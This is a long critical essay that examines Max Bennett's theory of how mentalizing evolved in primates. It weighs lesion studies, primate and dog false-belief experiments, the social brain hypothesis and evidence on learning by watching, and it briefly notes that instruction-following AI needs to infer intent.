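# Max Bennett on mentalizing: how primates came to model minds, and what AI needs to grasp what people mean

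## Bennett's account of how primates came to model minds

Max Bennett uses "mentalizing" to mean building and using a model of a mind, one's own or another's, including what that mind intends and knows. Psychologists more often speak of theory of mind, the ability to infer what another individual wants, knows or believes, which Bennett treats as one of several applications of mentalizing. He argues that mentalizing first appeared in early primates, when new areas of frontal cortex began to model older ones, and that primates modeled their own minds before applying the model to others. He also concludes that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that takes instructions has to infer what people mean by them.

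Bennett is an AI entrepreneur who taught himself neuroscience. (He is not Maxwell R. Bennett, the Australian neuroscientist.) He co-founded Bluecore, a company that built machine-learning systems such as product recommenders for large online retailers. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *A Brief History of Biological and Artificial Intelligence with Max Bennett*, he recalls being puzzled that such systems failed at things people find easy, like putting an outfit together. He read textbooks and wrote to neuroscientists. In 2021 he published two papers. One dates when behavioral abilities appeared in the line leading to humans, and the other, *Five Breakthroughs*, ties those abilities to changes in the brain. He then took a year off to write *A Brief History of Intelligence*, which came out in 2023.

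By a breakthrough Bennett means a single new capability that many physical changes together made possible and that animals then used in many ways. His comparison is the electrification of houses, where cables, switches and circuit boards served one purpose, and people then used it for reading at night, heating and telephoning. He counts five:

- Steering: early animals with left-right symmetry turned toward good stimuli and away from bad ones.
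- Reinforcing: early vertebrates learned by trial and error which actions pay.
- Simulating: early mammals played out possible actions internally before acting.
- Mentalizing: early primates modelled minds.
- Speaking: early humans acquired language and, Bennett thinks, music along with it.

Each depends on the one before. Mentalizing in particular is, on his account, simulating applied to a new object.

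### Two layers of one kind of model

The mechanism relies on a generative model, a system that learns hidden causes that account for its input. Given thousands of unlabelled photographs of faces, such a system might come to represent pose, lighting and expression. It can run in two directions, either taking an input and finding the hidden cause that fits it best, or starting from a cause and producing the input that cause would give, which amounts to imagining. It learns by comparing what it produces with the actual input and adjusting itself to reduce the difference, so it needs no labels. When Bennett writes that a brain area "explains" something, he means only that it models the hidden causes of that thing in this way.

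He proposes that the whole neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, works this way. In early mammals, the frontal part of this sheet corresponded to what is now the anterior cingulate cortex. Its input came from inside the brain, from the hippocampus, which tracks where the animal is and has been, and from the amygdala, which supplies goals simply as good and bad outcomes. An intent is the hidden cause that explains a path through a series of places. For example, a rat takes the left arm of a maze because it is after water. The same model can also run in reverse, turning an intent into a path the rat has not yet taken.

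This makes simulation possible. When the animal reaches a fork where the model's predictions conflict, it stops. The anterior cingulate prompts the hippocampus and the sensory areas to simulate the candidate routes. The basal ganglia, older structures that use dopamine to learn which actions lead to reward, respond to an imagined outcome much as they would to a real one. When imagining one route triggers enough dopamine, the animal moves.

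Primates added granular prefrontal cortex, which lies in front of and above the older frontal areas, and polysensory cortex, which lies toward the side and back of the brain and combines information from several senses. Bennett hypothesizes that together these regions form a generative model of the older generative model. Their input is the intent represented in the anterior cingulate, along with knowledge held in polysensory cortex. The hidden cause that explains an intent is a state of mind. Bennett calls this a "second order generative model" in his lecture slides, *The Evolution of Human Intelligence*.

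| | Older layer (early mammals) | Newer layer (early primates) |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | Anterior cingulate and sensory cortex | Granular prefrontal and polysensory cortex |
| What it has to account for | The animal's path through places | The intents of the older layer |
| Hidden cause it learns | Current intent | State of mind |
| What it produces when run forward | Paths that serve the intent | Intents that would arise in an imagined situation |

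Both columns perform the same computation on different inputs, which Bennett counts in the proposal's favor. Neocortex looks remarkably uniform under the microscope, so a new region should owe its function to its connections and would not have required a new circuit to evolve. A difference reflected in the regions' names slightly complicates this argument. "Granular" refers to a distinct layer of small, densely packed cells that the anterior cingulate largely lacks, so the uniformity is only approximate between the regions being compared.

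Bennett gives the example of a person who buys food for the week without being hungry. Suppose she has just had lunch. Her amygdala and hypothalamus register no hunger. The older layer, which learned to predict activity in those regions, can generate only paths that serve her current needs, perhaps a chair and a coffee, so it cannot simulate being hungry on Thursday. The newer layer learned which intents the older layer produces in which situations. When she imagines an empty fridge on Thursday evening, the newer layer predicts the intent she would have then, which is to find food.

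She still has to act on that forecast by reaching for the shelf. Bennett thinks the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a part of the granular cortex on the outer side of the frontal lobes, makes this possible by representing such goals and passing them down to the areas that plan movement. He cites scanning studies in which the region is more active when people choose a later reward over an immediate one, and evidence that people with impairments in this region have more trouble giving up the immediate reward. His account gives no rule for weighing forecast hunger against a present wish for coffee.

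Nothing in the newer layer restricts it to its owner's behavior. Say the shopper sees a man reach the till, pat his pockets and walk back out. Her model already connects states of mind to intents and intents to actions, and she can use it to look for the intent and the gap in knowledge that would make someone act like that. He meant to pay, and until he reached the till he did not know that his wallet was at home. In Bennett's proposal the newer layer tries out candidate intentions and states of knowledge until one fits, as the older layer tries out routes, and the result is theory of mind. Learning a skill by watching is a further use: the observer infers what a movement is for, imagines making it, and trains on the imagined practice. (Whether learning by watching really needs that inference is disputed.)

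Bennett credits the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis with proposing in 1997 that foresight and theory of mind draw on a common process.

### Evidence from scans and from damaged brains

Part of the case rests on the difference between mentalizing and emotional contagion, a reflex, also found in rodents, by which one animal takes on another's distress. In people, parts of the anterior cingulate respond both to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's, whereas reviews of scanning studies link theory-of-mind tasks to the polysensory areas and to granular areas of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes. This division matches Bennett's two layers. But neighboring regions can do different jobs without one modeling the other, so the claim that one does model the other needs separate evidence.

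Bennett's main evidence for the self-model is a study of patients with brain damage. In *Differential contributions of hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex to self-projection*, Kurczek, Wechsler and colleagues (2015) studied five people with damage to both sides of the medial prefrontal cortex, six with damage to both hippocampi, and healthy comparison participants. They gave each person a neutral cue word and asked for descriptions of a real past event, an imagined past event, an imagined present event and a future event. The prefrontal patients gave as much detail as healthy people but had trouble including themselves in the events, while the hippocampal patients included themselves as usual but gave little detail. These results fit the idea that the older system builds the scene and the newer one adds the self to it.

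Bennett has since stated the result more strongly than it was published. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he describes the prefrontal patients as "always absent" from their imagined worlds. *Self-related processing and future thinking* (Verfaellie, Wank and colleagues, 2019) reports that they used a smaller proportion of self-referring pronouns.

Later work has also made the split less clear. A review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, lists three experiments on imagined scenes, at least two of them from one team. In all three, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial area, described the scenes poorly. Pisani, Franco and colleagues (2025), in *The role of vmPFC in accessing the temporality of life events*, likewise treat it as established that damage to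 either the hippocampus or the ventromedial area makes it harder to construct past and future events. They favor the explanation that the ventromedial area calls up general knowledge, such as what a childhood or a retirement usually contains, and the hippocampus then assembles a scene from it. A self-model would be part of that general knowledge.

Results differ on whether ventromedial damage particularly affects imagining oneself. Verfaellie and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertossi and colleagues in which ventromedial patients did equally badly at imagining events that happened to themselves, to someone close and to someone distant, and used self-referring pronouns normally. But the healthy participants showed no advantage for events about themselves, so the experiment could not show whether the patients had lost one. Verfaellie and colleagues therefore set up a task in which healthy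 people did show this advantage. Eight ventromedial patients, eight patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes (which contain the hippocampus) and 32 healthy people each imagined five future events of their own, such as a Fourth of July cookout, and five in the life of someone familiar, such as a house cleaner surprised by an old friend. Healthy people gave more detail about their own futures, as did the temporal-lobe patients, although the latter's descriptions were poor overall. The ventromedial patients gave no more detail about their own futures than about the other person's.

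Two more findings support the same conclusion. People ordinarily remember words better after judging whether the words describe themselves, but Philippi, Duff and Denburg, in *Medial PFC Damage Abolishes the Self-reference Effect*, found no such advantage in patients with medial prefrontal damage. In *An asymmetry in past and future mental time travel following vmPFC damage*, ventromedial patients had difficulty projecting themselves into the future but not into the past. That is consistent with a system for anticipating one's own future needs, though Pisani and colleagues offer another interpretation, that imagining the future relies more on general knowledge because nobody has experienced it.

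These studies make a good case that the medial prefrontal cortex matters for thinking about oneself. They are weaker support for Bennett's two layers, because damage from strokes and burst blood vessels isn't confined to one layer. In the patients of Verfaellie and colleagues and those of Pisani and colleagues, the damage overlapped most in a zone that includes both Brodmann area 32, which Bennett counts as anterior cingulate, and area 10, which he counts as granular. Such patients have lost part of the granular region and part of the region it is supposed to model.

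The hardest case for him is one he cites himself. Bird, Castelli and colleagues, in *The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on 'Theory of Mind'* (2004), examined G.T., a 62-year-old retired teacher whose stroke had destroyed much of the medial frontal cortex on both sides, including the anterior cingulate and many of the spots that scanning studies had linked to theory of mind. Over the following months they gave her five kinds of test:

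- She put picture stories that turn on a character's mental state in the right order, three out of three.
- She scored 16 out of 16 on passages about double bluffs, white lies, persuasion and mistakes.
- She judged breaches of social norms about as well as matched controls, except that she called 10 of 14 accidental breaches embarrassing where controls averaged 13.3.
- She spotted 8 of 10 faux pas, at the low end of the normal range.
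- She performed adequately at matching descriptions to animated triangles that appear to bluff, mock or persuade each other.

Bird and colleagues concluded that the destroyed regions are not necessary for theory of mind. They warned against inferring necessity from scans alone, because a scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task would fail without it.

In *Five Breakthroughs*, Bennett answers that different parts of mentalizing depend on different brain areas. Reading another's emotions may depend on the ventromedial area, and working out what another can see or know may depend on the dorsolateral area and the temporoparietal junction, which G.T.'s stroke had largely spared. That might explain her scores, and her one clear lapse did concern a feeling, embarrassment. He gives the same explanation for a 2012 report of a patient who kept features of self-awareness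 after similar damage. But if G.T. could read minds with most of her anterior cingulate gone, then the newer layer can work without much of its main input. Perhaps a model, once learned, can survive the loss of what it was learned from, but then adult patients can tell us little about how it was learned. Her case also bears on the claim that foresight and theory of mind are the same ability used in two ways. She did badly on two tests of planning, scoring 1 out of 4 on each, and sometimes cooked for children who had long since left home. Neither planning test measured how well she anticipated needs, and her memory was poor, so the mismatch between her planning and her theory of mind is only suggestive.

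### Does the self-model come first?

Bennett gives three reasons for thinking that primates understand others by using a model of themselves. First, the newer layer takes its input from the animal's own anterior cingulate, so what it learns is about that animal. Second, the brain areas active when people think about themselves overlap with those active when they think about others. Third, children develop a concept of self before theory of mind.

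The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends the opposite order in a 2009 article, *How we know our own minds*. He argues that people know their own beliefs, wants and intentions by applying to themselves a faculty for reading other people. On his view, a person has direct access to her sensations and mental images, including inner speech, but not to these attitudes. She infers them, quickly and without noticing, from what she does, sees, says and imagines. Much of his evidence comes from cases of confabulation. When surgeons have cut the main connection between a patient's hemispheres, an experimenter can show an instruction to walk to the right hemisphere alone. The patient gets up and walks, and immediately gives a reason, such as fetching a drink, with no sign of doubt, even though the left hemisphere, which controls speech, never received the instruction.

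In Bennett's account, the brain systems that model minds are wired to have direct access to the individual's own intentions, but Carruthers denies that they have this access. Bennett's older layer is still closer to Carruthers's view than this contrast suggests. In *Five Breakthroughs*, the anterior cingulate infers an intent by observing the animal's path and context and working out why the animal is behaving that way. Such an intent is an interpretation of one's own behavior and could be mistaken, so Bennett's account is compatible with confabulation. The two still disagree about whether the ability to interpret behavior was first trained on the self or on other people, both in evolution and in each child's development.

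The overlap in scans cannot settle this, because it would appear whether people apply a model of themselves to others or use their ability to read others on themselves. The overlap is also incomplete. *Neural correlates of the self-reference effect* (Yaoi, Osaka and Osaka, 2015), summarizing earlier work, reports that judgments about oneself and about others both activate the medial prefrontal cortex more than judgments that involve no minds, but that comparing the two directly shows a gradient from the lower to the upper part of this region.

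Bennett's developmental argument compares unlike things. A toddler who has a concept of self, and can recognize herself in a mirror, has not necessarily attributed a belief to herself. The fair comparison is between children's grasp of their own beliefs and their grasp of other people's, and children do not clearly grasp their own beliefs first. In a study published in 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed three-year-olds a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils. Many of the children then said they had thought all along that there were pencils inside, and they did no better on this question than when asked what another child would think. Carruthers himself holds that childhood data cannot decide the matter, but the data at least remove one of the supports for Bennett's account.

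Evidence from patients could do more to decide between Carruthers and Bennett. A patient who accurately reports her own intentions, including ones she has not acted on, but cannot read anyone else's would count heavily against Carruthers. Bennett thinks the ability to model others is built from the ability to model oneself, so a patient who reads others well but can no longer model herself would count against him. G.T. comes close to this second pattern, but her case does not establish it. Her therapists noted poor insight into her problems, and on a questionnaire about everyday lapses she rated herself 29 out of 80, while her husband rated her 38. But underrating one's own forgetfulness is different from being unable to tell what one wants, and the theory-of-mind tests she took were all about other people. Asking the same patients matched questions about themselves and about other people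 would be more informative.

Bennett calls the scheme a first approximation, and a model rather than a theory. A model, in his usage, usefully approximates a set of phenomena, while a theory explains them comprehensively. He writes that many pieces of the scheme are "currently speculative". In another interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 181 Max Bennett* (2023), he says such approximations trade some explanatory power for fewer variables. After describing the mechanism for mentalizing to the Cognitive Revolution audience, he asked whether it was detailed enough to serve as a blueprint for building an AI, and answered, "Definitely not." This lack of detail also makes the model hard to test on patients, since it does not specify how much damage to which region should make a person lose her sense of herself, or how much of her understanding of others she should lose with it.

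## Whether primates read minds, and whether only primates do

In *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021), Bennett sets three conditions for concluding that an ability arose among the early members of a group. The ability should appear across the group, including in branches that split off early, and depend on the same inherited brain structures throughout. Outside the group, it should be absent or built differently. It should also have been useful to the group's early members, given how they probably lived. Bats and birds show why the second condition allows outsiders to have the ability if it is built differently. Both fly with modified front legs, but their last common ancestor had no wings and most of its other descendants have none either, so the simplest explanation is that flight evolved separately in each.

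Bennett's method traces only the line that leads to humans, so his claim that theory of mind emerged in early primates allows that other animals evolved it separately. The claim would be undermined if mammals in general had inherited the ability, or if the early branches of the primate tree lacked it.

### Expecting a mistaken person to act on the mistake

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the usual false-belief test for children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. Anne moves the marble to her own box, and the child has to say where Sally will think it is. Animals cannot answer this question, so researchers record where the animals look.

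Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while tracking their eyes. In one film, a person in a King Kong suit hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches. The man goes through a door to fetch a stick, and while he is away, King Kong switches haystacks and then runs off. The man returns and walks up the middle toward the haystacks, and the film stops before he strikes. An ape that expects him to act on his belief should look at the haystack where he last saw King Kong. In a second version, the man sees the switch and misses only the escape, so an ape cannot succeed in both versions by always looking at the first hiding place or always looking at the last.

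Thirty of 40 apes looked clearly at one of the two haystacks. Of those 30, 20 looked first at the one the man was predicted to choose, a split that chance could fairly easily produce (p = 0.098). The result was clearer with a film about a stolen stone hidden under a box, where 17 of 22 apes looked first at the predicted place (p = 0.016). Among the 29 apes that saw both films, Krupenye and colleagues found a reliable preference for the predicted location.

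Their supplementary results are less clear. When they repeated the haystack film with the same apes, the 19 to 12 split was not significant on its own. When they swapped the roles of the man and King Kong, 28 of 41 apes gave no clear look at either haystack, probably because they were staring at King Kong. The apes also did not reliably look ahead to the right place in the warm-up films, where the man knew where to search. The effect is a modest tendency in a group of apes, and it depends on the film.

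In *Macaques Exhibit Implicit Gaze Bias Anticipating Others' False-Belief-Driven Actions*, Hayashi, Akikawa and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on eight Japanese macaques, using three films. In one film, a man sees a toy go into one of two boxes and steps out of sight. Someone moves the toy to the other box, then takes it away before the man returns. The monkeys tended to look first, and for longer overall, at the box where he would expect to find the toy.

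Hayashi and colleagues then used a virus to put a receptor into neurons in five monkeys' medial prefrontal cortex, in a part that Bennett counts as granular. The receptor quiets neurons when a particular drug reaches it. After a dose of the drug, the monkeys no longer favored the predicted box, although they still followed moving objects and kept looking at places where something had gone out of sight. Monkeys that got the drug without the receptor, or had the receptor but got only saline, kept the preference.

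Of the animal results, this one supports Bennett most because it ties the behavior to the region he has in mind. It is in some tension with the case of G.T., who passed theory-of-mind tests despite her stroke. But G.T. had time to adapt and was answering explicit questions, while the macaques lost the use of the region temporarily and only had to look, so the results may concern different abilities.

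### Rules about behavior and records of what others saw

An animal could pass these tests without a concept of belief by following the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. It might have learned this rule from years of watching others. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation could apply to every false-belief test in which an object is moved.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed the goggles test to get around the problem. An animal first tries an unfamiliar object and learns whether it can see through it. It then watches someone else behind an object that looks the same. The other's behavior doesn't show whether they can see, so the animal has to draw on its own experience. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues used cloth barriers instead of goggles. They let 23 apes learn that a barrier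 was opaque and 24 learn that a similar one was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hides behind such a barrier while King Kong moves an object and then takes it away.

Thirteen apes in the opaque group and 17 in the see-through group looked at the boxes at the crucial moment. The apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, while the others showed no preference. The groups did not differ in their first looks, so the finding depends on total looking time. It fits Bennett's view that primates understand others through themselves, because the groups differed only in their own experience of the barrier.

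In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Bennett describes two people wearing goggles and holding food, and says the chimpanzee always approaches the one who can see. But according to Kano and colleagues, chimpanzees failed tests of this kind with visors and masks. They succeeded when competing for food, trying to steal more often from behind a screen they knew was opaque than from behind one they had seen through. Chimpanzees seem more likely to show the ability when they compete. *Vicarious representation* describes another experiment, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food and strongly preferred the piece that the dominant could not see.

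The rule can be extended to cover the barriers, as Kano and colleagues grant. An ape might learn that a certain cloth blocks a line of sight, and expect others to search where they last had a clear view. But an animal that uses such a rule already tracks what others have and have not seen. Researchers still dispute whether this amounts to representing a belief.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have described a system that would fall short of it. The system records the last place where someone encountered an object and predicts that the person will go there. It could pass every test described so far, but it would fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is, for instance when he doesn't realize that two things he saw at different times were the same thing. Kano and colleagues regard tests of this kind as the next step in research on apes.

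Daniel Horschler, Evan MacLean and Laurie Santos (2020) doubt the looking method. Attempts to repeat the original studies with human infants and adults have had mixed success, and they urge the same caution about apes and monkeys. Monkeys have also failed a related test. They look longer when a person who knows where something is searches in the wrong place, but not when a mistaken person searches in a place that doesn't fit the mistake. Kano, Call and Krupenye, in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests*, reply that the films in the successful tests show chases and thefts, which hold a primate's attention, while the failed tests used duller live scenes and animals that were often distracted. Their explanation is plausible, but they leave open whether the differences in procedure explain the results.

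Tests that require the animal to do something avoid some of these problems. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues had apes help a person who was trying to open a box. They found that the apes, as a group, took account of whether the person knew what was inside. In 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye had three male bonobos watch someone hide food under one of several cups. A human partner, who would hand over any food he found, either saw the hiding or sat behind a barrier. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when he had not seen. These bonobos had grown up around people, and the test compares knowledge with ignorance, so it doesn't test whether apes understand false beliefs. But it shows apes using what a partner doesn't know to get something they want.

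Bennett's account doesn't require primates to understand false beliefs, since reading intentions and knowledge would be enough. But a record of who saw what is much simpler than his second generative model. If such a record explains the results, the results give little reason to think that apes and monkeys have the model.

### Accidents, intentions and Belle's deceptions

In 1998, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested whether chimpanzees, orangutans and young children could read intentions. Their subjects first learned that a marker on a box meant a reward inside. An experimenter then marked one box deliberately and let the marker fall on another as if by accident. Each group chose the deliberately marked box more often than chance. Bennett overstates this in his interview when he says the animals "always" did. In the same year, Daniel Povinelli and colleagues found that chimpanzees did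 not favor a person who had spilled their juice by accident over one who had poured it away on purpose.

In a later experiment, described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, chimpanzees were taking food from a man on a stool, with a second food bucket some meters away. When he stood up and turned toward the bucket, they rushed there ahead of him. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from that direction, they stayed put longer, presumably because they thought he was going to answer it. His movement was the same both times, so a rule about posture alone can't explain the difference, though a rule that people go toward noises might. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* adds that chimpanzees do well with familiar goals and seem to struggle when an action has an unexpected outcome or no clear target.

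Bennett's most vivid evidence is a story he calls "more of an anecdote". Emil Menzel was studying how chimpanzees remember places in a one-acre wooded enclosure. He would show one of them, Belle, where he had put some food. She shared it with the group until another chimpanzee, Rock, began taking it all. Belle then started waiting until Rock looked away before going to the food. Rock responded by looking away on purpose and running after her once she moved. Belle then began leading him in the wrong direction and doubling back when he was far enough away.

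Bennett finds it very hard to see how an animal could do this without some understanding of other minds. But trial and error could explain much of it. Belle lost her food whenever she approached it with Rock watching, and Rock did better when he turned away first, so each had many chances to learn what worked. Learning less easily explains how quickly each responded to the other's new trick, and an anecdote gives no way to measure that speed.

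### How much of the primate tree the tests cover

Apes and macaques belong to the same branch of the primate tree. Hayashi and colleagues put their common ancestor at about 30 million years ago, so a shared ability would be at least that old. The first primates lived more than twice as long ago. To trace the ability back to them, Bennett needs evidence from the monkeys of the Americas and, above all, from lemurs and their relatives, whose line split off near the base of the tree.

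American monkeys offer some evidence of theory of mind. Capuchins, like chimpanzees, wait longer for food from a person who seems unable to hand it over than from one who seems unwilling, according to *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. Tonkean macaques stayed more than 95 percent of the time whatever the person did, so their waiting couldn't show whether they recognized the difference. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that marmosets attribute goals to another marmoset but not to a moving box. In 2013, MacLean and colleagues tested 96 lemurs from six species and found that those from species with larger groups were better at choosing food that a human competitor wasn't watching. But noticing where someone is facing is much simpler than inferring what they believe or intend. The evidence therefore supports an origin for theory of mind in early monkeys much better than one in the first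 primates.

### Dogs, horses and ravens

Bennett cites four works, including an online magazine article, to support the claim that other mammals lack theory of mind. In July 2021 he wrote that he was "not aware of any studies" showing that non-primate mammals can infer intentions. Miléna Trösch and colleagues had published one the year before, reporting that horses react differently to a person who won't give them food than to a person who is trying but can't.

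Britta Schünemann and colleagues published a similar experiment on 51 dogs later in 2021. An experimenter passed treats through a gap in a transparent partition and then stopped. She either pulled the treat back, dropped it as if by accident, or found the gap blocked. The dogs could walk around the partition to take the treat, and they waited longest when she had withheld it on purpose. In 2023 Christoph Völter and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and repeated the comparison in two experiments with 96 pet dogs. The dogs again reacted differently to unwillingness and inability, but they showed no later preference for the person who had tried to help.

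Chimpanzees and capuchins took essentially the same test as the dogs, so anyone who counts the result as intention-reading in primates needs a reason not to count it in dogs. The dogs might be responding to the look of a withdrawn hand, or drawing on years of being fed by people, but so might captive primates, which people have also fed for years.

Dogs may even be sensitive to false beliefs. Lucrezia Lonardo and colleagues (2021) showed 260 dogs food being moved from one bucket to another, and then a person recommended the empty bucket. The dogs followed her advice more often when she had missed the move than when she had seen it. Apes and infants tend to do the reverse in comparable tests, so it is unclear how the dogs interpreted her behavior.

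Bennett could answer that dogs and horses acquired the ability during domestication, when people bred animals that responded well to them. Testing wolves and other mammals that were never domesticated would help settle this. If they passed too, the simpler explanation would be that these species inherited the ability from a common ancestor, and the ability would then be older than the brain areas to which he attributes it.

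Bennett gives the same kind of answer about birds, whose apparent mind reading he attributes to convergent evolution. Ravens that have learned to use a peephole guard their hidden food when they hear another raven and the peephole is open, even if they can't see another bird. Scrub jays move food that another jay saw them hide, but mainly if they have stolen from others themselves. These results resemble the goggles test, since the birds seem to apply their own experience to a rival. Bennett argues that the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, that bird brains have since developed separately, and that if this ancestor had read minds, most mammals must have lost the ability. This last argument assumes that most mammals can't read minds, so the findings on dogs and horses weaken his case about birds too.

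### A thirst not yet felt

The evidence on anticipating future needs is even thinner. Bennett relies on a single comparison between primates and other mammals, which Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts published in 2006. They offered two squirrel monkeys a choice between one date and four. Dates make monkeys thirsty, and the experimenters had taken the water away. A monkey that chose one date got its water back after half an hour, while one that chose four had to wait three hours. The monkeys were not thirsty when they chose, and at first they preferred four dates, but over repeated trials they shifted toward choosing one. Rats given a similar choice with raisins kept taking the larger amount.

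Bennett reads this as evidence that the monkeys have foresight and rats do not. But the monkeys' choices shifted gradually, so they may simply have learned to avoid an option that had repeatedly ended badly. In 2009 Regina Paxton and Robert Hampton tried the procedure on rhesus monkeys, which did not come to prefer the smaller portion. The comparison with rats is weak evidence because the positive result came from two monkeys and another monkey species did not show it. Suddendorf and Corballis argued in the 1997 paper that Bennett credits that only humans can project themselves into the future in this way.

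Other evidence from primates concerns planning more broadly. Bonobos and orangutans have saved a tool that they would need hours later, though they may already have wanted the food it would get them. In his slides, Bennett dismisses food hoarding by rodents as an inborn response to falling temperatures. Scrub jays are harder to dismiss because they store food in a room where they have previously gone without breakfast, and Bennett again appeals to convergence to explain this.

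### Rank, alliances and fruit

Bennett supposes that early primates lived in groups with ranks and alliances, like many monkeys today. In such a group, an animal that can tell what others intend and know can judge whether a rival means to attack, pick allies who will stand by it, and take food or mates while a dominant animal isn't looking. Rank doesn't depend on strength alone. Low-ranking chimpanzees already benefit in a small way when they go for food that a dominant animal can't see.

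This argument draws on Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in complex groups. Dunbar's main evidence is that species with larger groups tend to have more neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham tested the idea on more than 140 primate species, using total brain size and allowing for how closely the species are related. Diet predicted brain size better than any of their social measures. Fruit-eaters had about a quarter more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight.

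Dunbar and Susanne Shultz answer this kind of finding by distinguishing what a large brain is for from what makes it possible. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a species may need a rich diet before it can evolve a large brain, whatever it then uses the brain for. They also hold that neocortex is a better measure than the whole brain. These are fair points, though a correlation between species can't show which of the two caused the other. Andreas Wartel, Patrik Lindenfors and Johan Lind reported in 2019 that the answer also changes with the data set and the statistical model. Brain size is a poor measure of social skill in any case. Among MacLean's lemurs, group size predicted how well a species did on the watching task, and brain size did not.

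This matters less to Bennett's argument than to Dunbar's. Bennett thinks eating fruit also gave primates a reason to anticipate future needs. Some fruit is ripe for only about three days and many animals compete for it, so it helps to set out before getting hungry. If one layer serves both foresight and theory of mind, the need for either could have favored its growth.

Bennett's picture of early primate society is a bigger problem. He cites a 2011 reconstruction by Shultz and colleagues for the claim that early primates lived in close-knit groups, but in that reconstruction the first primates foraged alone and group living began about 52 million years ago. Charlotte-Anaïs Olivier and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the ancestral primates lived mostly in pairs. In either case, the first primates had no ranks to climb or alliances to manage. The earliest monkeys fit his account better, and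 they also fit the experiments on false belief and intention better.

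## Whether learning by watching requires inferring goals

In the Brain Inspired interview, Bennett describes his breakthroughs as steadily adding new sources of learning. For primates, the new source is the skilled behavior of others. He told The Cognitive Revolution that wholesale copying isn't enough for animals or machines to learn this way. He thinks they can learn by inferring the demonstrator's goal and then "vicariously reinforcing yourself to do what they're trying to do."

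An animal could also learn by watching without inferring the demonstrator's goals. It might copy the movements, or notice what happens to the object and find its own way to produce the same result, which psychologists call emulation. Experiments that show only that animals learn by watching don't establish whether they inferred goals, copied movements or emulated.

### Lifting, poking and needless steps

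In 2005, Andrew Whiten, Victoria Horner and Frans de Waal published the best-known diffusion experiment, a test of how a technique spreads through a group. They built a device in which a blockage held food inside a pipe. A chimpanzee could free the food with a stick, either by lifting the blockage or by poking it backward. Out of sight of the others, they taught a high-ranking female from one group to lift and a high-ranking female from another to poke, and then let each group watch its expert. Of the 32 chimpanzees in the two groups, 30 learned to get the food, and most used their own expert's method. Some that discovered the other method later went back to the one their companions used. In a third group, which had no expert, none of the chimpanzees learned to get the food.

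Bennett cites this experiment as evidence of learning through observation, which it supports well, but it is poor evidence that the chimpanzees learned by inferring a goal. Both experts wanted the food, so an animal that had inferred only this would have had no reason to prefer lifting to poking. The watchers could have inferred a narrower goal, such as getting the blockage to rise, but they would have behaved the same way if they had simply reproduced what they saw happen to the device.

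Seeing the device work may not be enough either. In 2007, Lydia Hopper and colleagues used fishing line to move the parts of such a device with no chimpanzee operating it, and the apes that watched did not learn to use it. Seeing another animal operate it seems to help, perhaps because of the animal's movements or simply because watching a companion eat is interesting.

Horner and Whiten came closer to the question in another experiment from 2005. A person showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some of the steps, such as pushing the stick into a hole in the top, did nothing useful. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied these steps too. When it was transparent, they could see that the stick in the top only hit a barrier, and they mostly skipped the useless steps. The children copied the useless steps with both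 boxes.

The chimpanzees copied the demonstrator when the box was opaque, but kept only the actions that served the goal when it was transparent. This seems to support Bennett, but the demonstrator's goal was equally obvious with either box. The chimpanzees changed what they did because the transparent box gave them more information about the mechanism.

The children are harder for him to explain. They understand other people's intentions better than chimpanzees do, yet they copied more of what didn't matter. In 2007 Derek Lyons and colleagues found that children kept doing this even after being told to leave out anything silly or unnecessary. Perhaps children assume that an adult who does something deliberately has a reason for it, or they take the whole routine as the proper way to open the box. In both explanations the child reads the adult's intentions, but treats them as a reason to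 copy the movements.

Bennett accepts the general contrast. In *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* he reports the suggestion that chimpanzees focus on outcomes and readily change a technique to make it easier, while people also copy the actions themselves. On this view, human techniques improve over generations because learners preserve details that an animal interested only in the result would discard. If so, close copying is one of human culture's main advantages, which is in tension with his advice that a learner should look past the movements to the goal.

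A better test is to show a learner a failed attempt, so that the learner never sees the goal achieved. Andrew Meltzoff did this with 18-month-old children in 1995. An adult tried to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but his hand slipped off. The children then pulled it apart about as often as children who had seen him succeed, and far more often than children who had watched a mechanical device make similar movements. A child might still work out from the toy alone that it comes apart, but this kind of experiment could support Bennett's claim about other primates much more directly than the spread of a successful technique can.

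The other primate studies Bennett cites do not fully support his argument. In a 1987 experiment by Michael Tomasello and colleagues, young chimpanzees learned to rake in food after watching an adult, but did not learn the adult's special technique for awkwardly placed food. That result helped establish the idea of emulation. The two macaque studies he cites, from 2007 and 2019, tested whether monkeys could learn which objects brought a reward, and neither required a new motor skill.

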